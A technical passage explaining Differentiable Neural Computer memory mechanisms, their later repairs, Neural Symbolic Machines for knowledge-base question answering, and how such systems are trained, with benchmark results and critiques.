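After a full write, the write weights add up to 1, so the new write weighting replaces the old precedence. If the machine writes nothing, the precedence stays the same until the next write.

The link matrix has a row and a column for every location. Its entry $L_t(i, j)$ is close to 1 if the machine wrote to location $i$ next after location $j$:

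$$L_t(i,j) = \left(1 - w^{\text{write}}_t(i) - w^{\text{write}}_t(j)\right) L_{t-1}(i,j) + w^{\text{write}}_t(i)\, p_{t-1}(j)$$

The first term removes old links to and from any location the machine is now writing to. The second adds a link from the previously written location to the current one. Entries on the diagonal stay at 0, because a link from a location to itself would not lead to another location.

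Suppose the machine writes to locations 4, 2 and 7, each time with a weight of 1:

| Write to | Precedence afterwards | Links afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All on 4 | None |
| 2 | All on 2 | 4 → 2 |
| 7 | All on 7 | 4 → 2, 2 → 7 |

In the matrix, these links are $L(2,4) = 1$ and $L(7,2) = 1$, and every other entry is 0. To follow them, a read head multiplies its previous weighting by the matrix or by its transpose, which is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped:

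$$\mathbf{f}_t = \mathbf{L}_t\, \mathbf{w}_{t-1}, \qquad \mathbf{b}_t = \mathbf{L}_t^{\top}\, \mathbf{w}_{t-1}$$

The forward weighting $\mathbf{f}_t$ moves a head from 4 to 2 and then to 7. The backward weighting $\mathbf{b}_t$ moves it from 7 to 2 and then to 4. Moving forward from 7 gives all zeros because the machine has written nothing since it wrote to 7. The machine keeps the order of the writes even though consecutive writes went to non-adjacent locations.

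The head combines the backward weighting, the content lookup and the forward weighting into its final weighting, using three numbers that add up to 1, called the read modes. It still needs content lookup to find the first item of a list, because links only lead on from a row that the head has already read. It can find that item by, for example, a tag that the machine stored there.

The matrix records the order in which locations were written, which is not always the order of the list. If the machine in the example now updates location 2, the link 7 → 2 replaces the links 4 → 2 and 2 → 7, leaving no link from 4 to 7. A program with an ordinary linked list could change the middle item without changing the links.

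### Tests of reuse, resizing and links

Graves and colleagues tested the allocation system by having a DNC with ten memory locations copy ten random sequences, one after another. The sequences contained fifty vectors in all, and the feedforward controller could not hold the data itself, so the DNC had to reuse locations. The free gate was active while the DNC read each sequence back, and the allocation gate was active while it wrote the next one into the same locations. The DNC had therefore learned to free each location immediately after reading it.

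In another test, they trained a DNC with 256 memory locations to follow paths through random graphs, each given as a list of connections. Without retraining it, they then varied the number of locations and the number of connections, and counted how many paths of one to ten steps it followed perfectly. The DNC needed more locations for graphs with more connections, which fits other evidence that it stored each connection in a separate location. It also used extra memory when that was available. They suggest that a system could add locations automatically whenever all the existing ones became too full, which would in principle give it unlimited memory. This test is the main evidence in the 2016 work against Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about expandable memory.

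One experiment tested the link matrix by training DNCs with feedforward controllers to copy sequences of up to 100 six-bit vectors, in 20 runs with the links and 20 without. With the links, the error fell abruptly when a machine found a copying procedure that also worked on longer sequences. Without them, the machines could not easily solve the task. The comparison shows how much a DNC depends on its links for copying. A Neural Turing Machine can copy without such links by stepping through neighbouring locations, which a DNC cannot do.

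### What the link matrix costs

The link matrix has one entry for every pair of locations, so its size grows with the square of the number of locations. The largest memory in the 2016 experiments had 512 locations, which required a link matrix of 262,144 entries. With a million locations, the machine would have to update a trillion entries at every step.

Most entries in the link matrix are close to zero, however, so Graves and colleagues tried an approximation. It keeps only the $K$ largest entries of the write weighting and of the precedence weighting, rescales each set to add up to 1, and uses them to update the links. It then deletes every link weaker than $1/K$. Since no row or column of the matrix adds up to more than 1, at most $K$ links can survive in each. Storage grows in proportion to $N$, the number of locations, and computation in proportion to $N \log N$, because of the sorting.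 In practice, $K = 8$ was enough for any size of memory, which leaves at most 4,096 links among 512 locations. On the copying task, a version with $K = 5$ learned about as well as one with the full matrix.

Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, also made the reads and writes sparse. They stored the links in two sparse tables, one for each direction, with at most eight links per row. At 2,048 locations, their sparse DNC was about 440 times faster than the original and used about 240 times less memory. They could not compare larger sizes because the original exceeded the computer's memory. To keep the code simple, they passed no gradients through the links. They also left out the free gates, since a machine with a much larger memory needs to reuse it less. Instead, they wrote new data to the least recently accessed location.

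### Answering questions about short stories

bAbI is a set of 20 types of artificial question about short stories, published by Facebook. In one example, John is in the playground and picks up a football, and the question is where the football is. Graves and colleagues trained single DNCs on all 20 types together, with 10,000 questions of each type, and fed in the stories one word at a time. The best run had a mean error of 3.8% and failed two types, where failure means an error above 5%. The best earlier system trained on all the types together had a 7.5% error and failed six.

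The average run was much worse. Over 20 runs from different random starting weights, the mean error was 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and the mean number of failed types was 11.2. The 3.8% and the 16.7% may not describe the same set of runs, because the researchers chose one configuration for its average error and another for its best single network. The best run shows what a DNC can learn, but a single training run would probably have produced a much worse network.

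Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, looked for the cause of this variation. A DNC's output combines what it reads from memory with a direct signal from the controller. In runs that failed, the memory had almost no influence on the answers. They suspected that the controller learned quickly through the direct connection while the memory's output was still noise, and that training then never relied on the memory. When they randomly switched off parts of the direct connection during training, in a version without the link matrix, the mean error fell from 17.6% to 9.7%. Normalising the machine's internal signals as well reduced it to 6.3%.

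One type of question accounts for most of the error in the best original run. In "basic induction", a story lists people, their animals and some colours, and the machine has to infer one person's colour from another person with the same animal. The best run got 55.1% of these questions wrong, compared with 12.0% for positional reasoning and an average of about 0.5% for the other 18 types. Franke and colleagues found that in more than half of the induction stories the correct colour appears more than once. A network can therefore do fairly well by counting colour words and otherwise guessing, and training tends to get stuck on that strategy. They pretrained an improved DNC on stories in which all the colours and animals were different, then trained it further on the original stories, after which its error on basic induction fell to zero.

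They also found that the original DNC used only content lookup when it answered a question. Removing the links, which took up about half of the memory needed for training, raised the mean error only from 16.7% to 17.6% and reduced the spread between runs. This makes sense because the facts that answer a question are often separated by irrelevant sentences, so the next thing written is seldom the next thing needed. The bAbI scores are therefore evidence about content lookup rather than links. The copying test is much better evidence about links.

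Rae and colleagues thought that the Neural Turing Machine did poorly on bAbI because it could not allocate memory effectively. Their sparse DNC averaged 6.4% error. A later variant, in *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (2023), reached 2.5% with a spread of only 0.1 points, so the large variation between runs can be avoided with this kind of memory. Content lookup has lasted better than the other mechanisms. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) treats the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a DNC with content lookup but no erasing or links.

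### Three defects and their repairs

In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) examined the activity inside trained DNCs and found a fault in each method a DNC uses to find a memory row.

**Noisy lookup.** A key often contains only a label, which is used to find the data stored beside it. But cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole row, including the data. Suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), with the label in the first two places. One row has exactly this label and the data (2, 2). Another has the label (0.8, 0.6) and the data (0.1, 0.1). Their similarities to the key are 0.33 and 0.95, so the wrong row gets more weight. Even when the right row scores highest, large data values push all the scores towards zero, and the softmax then spreads the weight over many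 rows.

A mask fixes this problem. With each key, the controller outputs a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the machine multiplies both the key and every row by this mask before comparing them. In the example, a mask of (1, 1, 0, 0) changes the similarities to 1 and 0.96, so the correct row matches best. In practice the mask values never go below 0.1, because a lower limit of zero slowed learning. The controller can also change the mask between lookups. In a test where it had to find pairs first by their first half and later by their second half, the mask changed when the queries switched halves.

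The free gates lower a row's usage but don't erase its contents. If a machine tags the start of each list, copies the list and frees its rows, the old tag stays in memory until something overwrites it. When the machine then searches for the start of the next list, both tags match equally well, and the read returns a mixture of the two rows.

Csordás and Schmidhuber therefore multiply each row by its retention $\psi_t(i)$ before each write, which nearly erases a row when the machine frees it. Shrinking a row would not normally stop it from matching, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length. The method works only because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which dominates once the row is small enough and drives the similarity towards zero. For the row to shrink that much, the free gates must be very close to 1, which the researchers say is usual in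 practice.

Links blur when a write is spread over several locations. Suppose the machine writes to location 4, then splits the next write, with 0.9 on location 2 and 0.1 on location 5, and then writes to location 7. A read head that moves forward from 4 has weights of 0.9 on 2 and 0.1 on 5. After another move it has a weight of 0.82 on 7, and the other 0.18 is lost. These losses compound along a list. Links also fade when later writes put a small weight on the locations they connect. If every write puts 0.01 on each of the two locations, a link of 1 falls to 0.36 after fifty writes.

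The repair here brings back the Neural Turing Machine's sharpening step and applies it to the forward and backward weightings. With an exponent of 3, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.999 and 0.001, and the next move puts all the weight on location 7. Sharpening reduces the effect of the noise in the link matrix but doesn't remove it.

The repairs made the most difference when a machine had to reuse its memory many times. Csordás and Schmidhuber gave DNCs 16 locations and asked them to copy between 2 and 14 sequences of up to eight vectors each. The original design failed, producing blurry output. With wiping and sharpening, it copied everything without error. The ten-location demonstration from 2016 had shown that reuse was possible, but not that it would keep working over more repetitions. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that the original solves shorter versions by learning a different tag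 for each repetition, which can't continue indefinitely, but they could not confirm this because the keys are hard to interpret. Sharpening also led the read head to follow the links through every sequence. Without it, the head hardly used the links and relied on content lookup instead.

On bAbI, they retrained the original design in their own set-up, which adds three blank steps before each answer, and compared it with four combinations of the repairs:

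| Version | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|
| Original design, retrained | 16.9 ± 5.2 |
| Wiping and sharpening | 15.3 ± 3.5 |
| Masking, wiping and sharpening | 11.0 ± 3.8 |
| Masking and sharpening | 10.5 ± 1.9 |
| Masking and wiping | 9.5 ± 1.6 |

The best version cut the error by 43%. Masking contributed most, since the version without it barely improved on the original. Sharpening made the results slightly worse, both here and on a task of recalling which block came after a given one. Csordás and Schmidhuber recommend deciding task by task whether to use it. Questions on basic induction, path finding, positional reasoning and basic deduction account for 7.9 of the remaining 9.5 points of error. On induction and positional reasoning, the best version did no better than the original.

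## How a Neural Symbolic Machine writes programs for an interpreter

In a Neural Symbolic Machine, the neural network only writes a short program, and ordinary software stores the data and carries out the operations. The machine therefore has none of the errors that come from reading or writing many memory locations at once, and does not need masking, wiping or sharpening to reduce them. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016; final version presented at a conference in 2017) used this design to answer questions such as "what college did jeff corwin go to" from Freebase, a public database of general facts.

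Each fact in Freebase joins two entities by a property, as in (Abraham Lincoln, PlaceOfBirth, Hodgenville). Numbers and dates count as entities too. After removing administrative properties and those whose values are text, Liang and colleagues had 82 million entities, 23,000 properties and 417 million facts.

A Neural Symbolic Machine searches and sorts data with ordinary code instead of a trained network, because learned operations don't carry over perfectly to inputs larger than those in training. The Neural Symbolic Machines paper cites the Neural Turing Machine as one example. Code that finds the largest of three numbers also finds the largest of three million. The network only has to learn which functions to call and on what inputs. Gradients cannot pass through the interpreter, so the network learns by trial and error from the answers its programs return, using a method called REINFORCE.

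### Four functions

The interpreter runs a small part of Lisp, a programming language in which an expression is a list in parentheses with the function's name first. A program is a series of expressions followed by the word Return. In the table, $r$ is a variable that holds a list of entities, and $p$ is a property.

| Expression | Result |
|---|---|
| (Hop $r$ $p$) | Every entity that can be reached from an entity in $r$ by following $p$ |
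| (ArgMax $r$ $p$) | The entities in $r$ with the largest value of $p$ |
| (ArgMin $r$ $p$) | The entities in $r$ with the smallest value of $p$ |
| (Filter $r_1$ $r_2$ $p$) | The entities in $r_1$ that $p$ links to some entity in $r_2$ |

If $K$ is the set of all facts, the definitions of Hop and Filter are

$$\text{Hop}(r, p) = \{e_2 : e_1 \in r,\ (e_1, p, e_2) \in K\}$$

$$\text{Filter}(r_1, r_2, p) = \{e_1 \in r_1 : (e_1, p, e_2) \in K \text{ for some } e_2 \in r_2\}$$

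ArgMax keeps an entity if its value of $p$ is at least as large as that of every other entity in the list. The formula in Liang and colleagues' paper compares each value only with other values for the same entity. Taken literally, it would return every city that has a population, so it is probably a mistake.

The language has no loops or conditions. Liang and colleagues judged that most questions of this kind don't need them, and that new functions would be easy to add.

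### From a question to an answer

In a conference talk with the same title, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2017) traced the question "Largest city in US?" through the machine. The network writes this program:

```lisp
(Hop R1 !CityIn)
(ArgMax R2 Population)
Return
```

The property CityIn links a city to its country, and the exclamation mark reverses the direction.

Before the network writes anything, a separate program called an entity linker matches names in the question to entries in Freebase. It links "US" to the entry for the United States, and the interpreter stores this entry as the variable R1. The network then writes one token at a time. Each token is a parenthesis, a function, a variable, a property or Return. Whenever the network closes an expression, the interpreter runs it and stores the result in a new variable.

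| Event | Action of the interpreter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The entity linker finds "US" | Stores the entity | R1 = United States |
| The network writes (Hop R1 !CityIn) | Follows CityIn backwards from R1 | R2 = list of US cities |
| The network writes (ArgMax R2 Population) | Compares the cities' populations | R3 = New York City |
| The network writes Return | Ends the program | Answer: New York City |

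The network has written eleven tokens without handling any population figures, and the same program would work if Freebase listed ten times as many cities. But the program depends on the entity linker, whose results include the correct starting entity for about 94% of questions.

### The key-variable memory

The network is a sequence-to-sequence model, which consists of two recurrent networks. An encoder reads the question word by word, and a decoder writes the program. Both use a simplified version of the LSTM with a state of 50 numbers. When the decoder chooses a token, it also compares its state with the encoder's state at each word, so it can draw on any part of the question. The whole network has only about 80,000 adjustable weights.

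A name like R2 refers to something different in every question, so the network can't learn a fixed meaning for it. Each variable therefore gets a key, a vector of 50 numbers that the network produces while processing the question. For an entity in the question, the key is the average of the encoder's states over the words that name it. For a computed result, the key is the decoder's state at the closing parenthesis. The network uses only the key and the name, while the interpreter stores the value.

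A new variable joins the list of tokens that the decoder can write, represented by its key vector. The decoder gives every permitted token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the decoder chooses R2 the same way it chooses ArgMax. In training, the signal from this choice passes back through the key to the step that produced it, and the network learns to make keys that are useful later.

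A Neural Turing Machine also uses learned keys, but its lookup returns a weighted average of memory rows. In a Neural Symbolic Machine, the decoder writes one name, and the interpreter fetches the exact list stored under that name. The model learns continuous keys that refer to discrete data.

Liang and colleagues also replace every word that names an entity with the token ENT, so the network receives "largest city in US" and "largest city in France" as the same four tokens. It computes the same key for R1 in both cases, although R1 holds a different country in each. Ordinary programs bind variables in the same way. The replacement discourages the network from memorising a program for a particular entity, and it raised the score by 2.0 points on the validation questions, which were held back from training to check progress.

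Because the network doesn't receive the values the interpreter computes, it has no direct way to detect a mistake such as a Hop returning a list of states when the question is about cities. Liang and colleagues suggested letting the network read the interpreter's output in future work.

### How the interpreter narrows the choice of tokens

If the network could choose freely among 23,000 properties, its programs would rarely return anything useful. The interpreter therefore gives the decoder a list of valid tokens at every step, and the decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.

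Some of these restrictions come from the grammar, which requires a function after an opening parenthesis and a variable after Hop. Others depend on the data. After "(Hop R1", the decoder may only write a property that at least one entity in R1 has. If R1 is the United States, the decoder cannot write PlaceOfBirth, since a country has no birthplace. This check also works for later variables because the interpreter runs each expression as soon as it is complete, so the result is already available.

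The data check cuts the average number of properties to choose from from 23,000 to fewer than 100. For a program that uses two properties in a row, this cuts the number of combinations from about 529 million to fewer than 10,000. Liang and colleagues credit the check with making it possible to learn from answers alone, but did not report the machine's score without it.

A valid token can still be wrong. If Freebase lists a person's parents, siblings and children, all three properties pass the check, and the network sometimes confused properties like these. A wrong property can also give the right answer. For example, PlaceOfBirth correctly answers a question about where someone died if they were born in the same town. Such spurious programs complicate training.

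### Scores on WebQuestionsSP

Liang and colleagues tested the machine on WebQuestionsSP, a set of real questions that people had typed into Google. Yih, Richardson and colleagues had added a full database query to each question that Freebase could answer, as described in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2016). The set has 3,098 training questions and 1,639 test questions.

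The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of returned answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that the system returns):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For example, the dataset lists "writer" and "lawyer" as Michelle Obama's occupations. A system that returns only "lawyer" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The reported score is the average F1 over all questions, times 100.

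The previous best system was STAGG, which builds a query in stages and scores each candidate with hand-chosen features. Yih and colleagues trained it once from answers alone and once from the full queries.

| System | Training data | F1 | Questions answered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGG | Answers | 66.8 | 58.8 |
| Neural Symbolic Machine | Answers | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| STAGG | Full queries | 71.7 | 63.9 |

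Liang and colleagues conclude that their machine closes half the gap between weak and full supervision. That is about right for F1, where it gains 2.2 of the 4.9 points, but it gains only 0.7 of 5.1 points on questions answered exactly. The comparison is also between two different designs, since the experiments did not include a Neural Symbolic Machine trained on full queries.

Weak supervision avoids the expense of annotating programs, but that expense may be small for these questions. Yih and colleagues built an interface that let an expert choose the parts of a query from menus. On 50 sampled questions, this took an average of 21 seconds each, compared with 82 seconds to find the answers on the Freebase website.

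### How much composition the scores show

Programs that build on their own earlier results are the main reason for having variables at all. Liang and colleagues report that performance "doesn't decrease much" with longer programs, and they conclude that the machine captures compositionality, the combining of simple steps into more complex ones. Their breakdown by program length gives only limited support for this:

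| Expressions in the program | Share of programs (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 62.9 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 29.8 | 59.9 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 70.3 |

Nearly two thirds of the programs have only one expression. These never reuse a computed result, so they test only whether the machine can choose a function, an entity and a property. F1 is 13.6 points lower for programs with two expressions. It rises again with three, but Liang and colleagues note that these programs use fewer properties and mostly answer a few types of question, such as who plays a character or which college someone attended. Two-expression programs use a wider variety of properties, so their F1 of 59.9 probably better measures how well the machine combines steps.

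The layout of Freebase also makes some programs longer. For "what college did russell wilson go to?", the machine wrote a program with three expressions. Freebase keeps a separate record for each period of someone's education, so the program needs one Hop from Russell Wilson to his education records and another from those records to the schools. A Filter then keeps only the schools that Freebase classes as a college or university. The program combines three steps, but the question asks about only one relation, and the same pattern works for anyone's college.

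Most of the machine's programs were short, partly because most of the dataset's questions need only a short program. Yih and colleagues describe many of the questions as "simple". Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RouterKGQA*, found that 63.6% of the test questions need a single step through the graph and only five need three or more. A better test of composition would leave certain combinations of properties out of training and then ask about them, but Liang and colleagues did not report such a test.

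It is also unclear how often the trained machine used ArgMax. In the paper, the first search for training programs allows only Hop, and the next allows Hop and Filter, but according to the slides for the 2017 talk, the later stage allowed all the functions. The largest-city question shows how the design works, but it is not evidence that the trained machine answered many such questions.

### Neural Programmer keeps its results soft

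Another approach gives a network ready-made operations but keeps every choice differentiable. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) did this for questions about tables. At each of four steps, the network produces one set of probabilities over the operations, such as sum, count and "greater than", and another over the table's columns. The system applies every operation to every column and adds up the results, weighted by these probabilities. A row selector, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each row, carries results from step to step.

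Suppose a one-column table lists attendances of 1,200, 1,800 and 2,500, and the question is "how many games had more than 1,500 in attendance?" If the network puts a probability of 0.9 on "greater than" and 0.1 on "reset", which selects every row, the row selector becomes 0.1, 1 and 1. If the next step is a count with probability 1, the answer is 2.1. The correct answer is 2, and gradient descent can reduce the error by shifting probability from "reset" to "greater than". After training, the system takes only the most probable operation and column at each step, so the selector is 0, 1 and 1, and the count is exactly 2.

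Soft choices make the search for a program much easier, because each training step gets a signal from all the possible programs at once. In *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016) trained a later version with 15 operations from answers alone. It correctly answered 34.2% of questions about real tables, close to the 37.1% of the best conventional system. When they tried discrete choices and REINFORCE instead, the network failed to learn. They thought this was because it had to search millions of programs per question and almost never found one that earned a reward. They also pointed out that the Neural Symbolic Machine, which did learn with discrete choices, used only two operations and three steps, so its programs were much simpler.

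But a soft result needs a number for every row, even the rows that don't matter. Even with ordinary tables, Neelakantan and colleagues could train only on those with fewer than 100 rows, because larger ones exhausted their graphics processor's memory. A selector over Freebase would need 82 million numbers, or about 330 megabytes at four bytes each. With four steps and batches of 20 questions, as in their experiments, the selectors alone would take 26 gigabytes. A soft Hop would also have to weigh all 23,000 properties, and so go through all 417 million facts at every step. Liang and colleagues avoid this by storing only the list that an expression returns and giving the network the list's name.

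### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Scores on WebQuestionsSP have since risen from 69.0 to 86.4, the F1 that RouterKGQA, a system by Yuan and colleagues, reached in March 2026. It divides the work in a similar way. A language model with seven billion weights writes a path of properties and a set of constraints, and ordinary code turns these into a database query. If the path reaches no answer, a general language model looks for a better one. The constraints work much like Filter. In a version without the repair stage, removing them lowered F1 from 84.7 to 75.6.

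This system learned from the full queries, so its score should be compared with the 71.7 of fully supervised STAGG rather than with weakly supervised results.

In other recent systems, a language model reads facts from the database and gives the answer itself. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight-over-Graph*, reported an F1 of 81.3 in October with GPT-4o. They trained the component that selects the facts but did not train GPT-4o for the task. *Ontology-Guided Evidence Path Inference for Multi-hop Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports 76.8. Yuan and colleagues also reran several older systems on one copy of Freebase. The two that write database queries scored 77.9 and 82.1, while the three in which a language model picks the answers scored between 70.2 and 75.3. Executing a query seems to help find complete sets of answers, though training on annotated queries may account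 for part of the difference.

GPT-4o-mini scored 48.6 in their tests without any database, well below a Neural Symbolic Machine with 80,000 weights and an interpreter. All these experiments use language models that are no longer among the strongest, so they probably understate what is possible at the end of 2026. (The "NSM" in many recent tables of results is a different system, which He and colleagues published in 2021.)

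High scores on this benchmark call for some caution. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 100 of the test questions by hand and judged only 52% of the answers correct. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The benchmark's answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005, and its answer to a question about the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Yih and colleagues had found 94% of their query labels correct in a sample of 50, but they checked the labels against Freebase as it stood in 2015. Zhang and colleagues also counted outdated answers and unclear questions as faults. A system can therefore score 86 by agreeing with the annotators, even where their answers are wrong or out of date. A lead of a few points is weak evidence that one system answers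 questions better than another.

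## How the systems are trained

Neural Turing Machines and DNCs learn by gradient descent through their memory, while a Neural Symbolic Machine has to find working programs by trying them. The soft memory access used in the first two gives a much better training signal, but each step takes more computation as the memory grows. The discrete access used in Neural Symbolic Machines takes little computation at any memory size but is much harder to learn.

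### Sending error signals back through memory

Backpropagation is the usual way to calculate the slope of the error with respect to each weight in a network. It starts at the error and works backwards through each operation, multiplying the slopes along the way. For a recurrent network, backpropagation through time runs the whole sequence forwards, keeps the intermediate results, and then works back from the last time step to the first.

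In a Neural Turing Machine, some of this signal travels through the memory. Let $\mathbf{g}_t$ be the slope of the error with respect to the vector a head reads at step $t$. The read sends $w_t(i)\,\mathbf{g}_t$ back to row $i$, so the rows with the most weight get most of the signal. Let $\mathbf{G}_t(i)$ be the total signal that has reached row $i$ from later steps. Going back through a write with erase vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ gives

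$$\mathbf{G}_{t-1}(i) = [\mathbf{1} - w_t(i)\,\mathbf{e}_t]\,\mathbf{G}_t(i)$$

and the vector that the head added at that step receives $\sum_i w_t(i)\,\mathbf{G}_t(i)$. (These formulas leave out a row's effect on later content lookups, which backpropagation also counts.)

If no write changes a row, the error signal passing back through it is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, as in an LSTM cell with a closed gate. Suppose a machine writes a value at step 1 with weight 0.9 and reads it at step 100 with weight 0.8. With no other writes to the row, 0.72 of the signal gets back to the controller's output at step 1. In a simple recurrent network that multiplies the signal by 0.9 at each step, almost nothing would be left. But writes spread over several rows weaken the signal as well as the stored data. If each of the 98 intervening steps put a weight of just 0.01 on that row with a full erase,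 only 0.27 of the signal would get back.

Training also has to improve the weighting itself. For a softmax lookup with scores $s_i$, the slope of the error $E$ is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial s_i} = w_i\,(\mathbf{M}(i) - \mathbf{r}) \cdot \mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector the head read. The bracket compares row $i$ with what the head actually read, and $w_i$ scales the result. A location with no weight therefore sends no signal to its score, even if it holds exactly the right data. This is why Graves and colleagues made their reads and writes "blurry" enough to involve every location to some degree.

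### The cost of touching every location

With soft access, the time for each step grows in proportion to the number of memory locations. Backpropagation also needs the memory's contents at every earlier step, so a straightforward program saves a full copy each time. Rae and colleagues found that training a Neural Turing Machine on a sequence of 100 steps used about 30 megabytes with 64 locations and 29 gigabytes with 64,000. With a million locations, one forward and backward pass took 12 seconds.

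Their alternative, Sparse Access Memory, reads only the few rows that best match the key, typically four or eight, and sets every other weight to zero. An index finds approximate best matches without checking every row, so the search time grows only with the logarithm of the memory size. Each write goes to the rows the machine has just read, to the least recently used row, or to a mixture of these.

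Each step changes only a few rows, so the program can record those changes and undo them one by one during the backward pass instead of storing full copies of the memory. With 64,000 locations, the 100 steps used 7.8 megabytes in addition to the 53 needed to set up the network. With a million locations, one pass took 7 milliseconds, about 1,600 times faster than the original.

Gradients still pass through the selected rows, but the other rows get no signal at that step, which could have made learning harder. Rae and colleagues compared the sparse and dense designs on copying, sorting and recalling the value paired with a key, using 30 random seeds. The sparse design learned to copy about as quickly as the dense ones and learned the other two tasks faster. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for a dense version, so the settings did not favour the sparse design.

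### Sensitivity to settings, seeds and starting memory

Training can fail even with a usable gradient. Multiplying many slopes together can make the gradient very large, and a single oversized update can ruin a network. In 2014, Graves and colleagues therefore clipped every component of the gradient to between −10 and 10. For the DNC, Graves and colleagues applied the same limits to the signals entering the controller. They also chose settings such as the learning rate through large grid searches, which try many combinations, and trained 20 networks from different random starting weights in each experiment. The networks' bAbI scores varied widely depending on those weights.

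Other programmers had trouble reproducing the Neural Turing Machine. Collier and Beel found seven public versions. In three of them, gradients reportedly sometimes became "NaN" (not a number), which stopped training. One possible cause is dividing zero by zero during sharpening, though Collier and Beel did not trace the cause.

Collier and Beel suspected that the memory's starting contents mattered, because these differed between the public versions. Five filled the memory with random numbers, one used a small constant, and one learned the starting contents during training. Collier and Beel trained ten networks with each method on three tasks. The table shows how many times faster the typical network reached nearly zero error with a constant of one millionth than with the other two methods.

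| Task | Compared with learned contents | Compared with random contents |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sequence | 3.5 | Random contents failed in the time allowed |
| Copy a sequence several times | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Recall the item after a given one | 1.15 | 5.3 |

Starting the memory with random values, the most common choice, gave the worst results on two of the three tasks. Random values may interfere with content lookup, because a key can match a row that the machine has never written to. When the memory started with constant values, the Neural Turing Machine trained stably and learned about as fast as Google's DNC code. Some of the Neural Turing Machine's reputation for instability seems to have come from details that the 2014 paper did not specify.

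### Starting with easy examples

A curriculum starts a network on easy examples and moves to harder ones as the network improves. Graves and colleagues found curricula essential for the DNC in every experiment except bAbI.

To train a network to follow paths through random graphs, the researchers used a curriculum of lessons in a fixed order. Each new lesson increased at least one of three things: the number of points in the graph, the number of connections leaving each point, or the number of steps in the path. They tested the network on the current lesson after every 100 batches of training and moved it to the next lesson once it got 90% of the examples completely right. One training example in ten came from an earlier lesson, because on some tasks networks that trained only on the current lesson got worse at the earlier ones.

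A curriculum probably helps because a one-step path needs only one correct lookup. On a seven-step path, an early mistake sends all the later lookups to the wrong place, so an untrained network learns little from the error.

The network needed more help learning to find the shortest path between two points. Its own moves determine where it goes next, so one mistake can take it to a point that a shortest path would never visit. During training, the researchers mixed the network's moves with those of an ordinary planning program, which recalculated a shortest path from wherever the network was.

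Rae and colleagues doubled the maximum difficulty each time the error fell below a threshold. Longer sequences take longer to process, so adding one item at a time would have made total training time grow with the square of the final length. With about the same amount of computer memory, they could give the dense machines 64 memory locations and the sparse ones two million. The sparse machines reached harder levels on all three tasks, and on one task their training reached sequences of more than 4,000 steps.

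### Learning from rewards alone

When a system chooses one program or one memory cell, it can try the choice and see how well it does. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, turns such trials into a gradient. The aim is to maximise the expected reward for a question $x$:

$$J = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, R(a)$$

Here $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the network writes program $a$, and $R(a)$ is the program's reward. In a Neural Symbolic Machine, the reward is the F1 of the answer, and it arrives only when the program is complete. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, which gives

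$$\nabla J = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,[R(a) - B]\,\nabla \log P(a \mid x)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the slopes with respect to all the network's weights. The sum is an average over programs, so the system can estimate it from a sample of them. The system needs the slopes of the network's probabilities, which it can calculate, but not those of the interpreter. The baseline $B$ is the average reward. Subtracting it makes the estimated slopes less noisy without changing their expected value. Training makes programs that do better than average more likely and the others less likely.

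Suppose only one program earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the network gives the good program a probability of $p$. If each program had its own softmax score, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the good program's score would be $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.2$ this is 0.16, and learning is quick. At $p = 10^{-6}$ the slope is also about one in a million, and the system would need a million attempts on average to earn one reward. Sparse rewards therefore stall REINFORCE at the start of training.

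Liang and colleagues estimated the gradient from a beam instead of random samples. A beam search extends several partial programs at once and keeps only the most probable ones after each token. REINFORCE still converged slowly and often settled on a poor solution. A small beam often drops the good program, and then every remaining program has a gradient of zero. A large beam is slow, and the good program still has a tiny share of the probability.

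### Keeping the best program found so far

Their remedy begins with a separate search, called iterative maximum likelihood. For each training question, the machine generates programs with a beam of 100 and keeps the one with the highest reward, preferring shorter programs when rewards tie. Training then makes the kept programs more likely, as if a person had supplied them, and the improved network searches again. The process usually converged after five to eight rounds.

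This works much faster because the slope is no longer tiny when the program is unlikely. In the example above, the slope of $\log P$ with respect to the good program's score is $1-p$, which is nearly 1 even when $p$ is one in a million. The machine can therefore learn from a good program as soon as it finds one.

The search has its own curriculum. For the first ten rounds, programs could have at most two expressions and use only Hop. The next stage allowed three expressions and added Filter, but limited Hop to the properties in the question's best program from the first stage. The best programs averaged an F1 of 89.5 on the training questions, compared with 78.5 without the curriculum.

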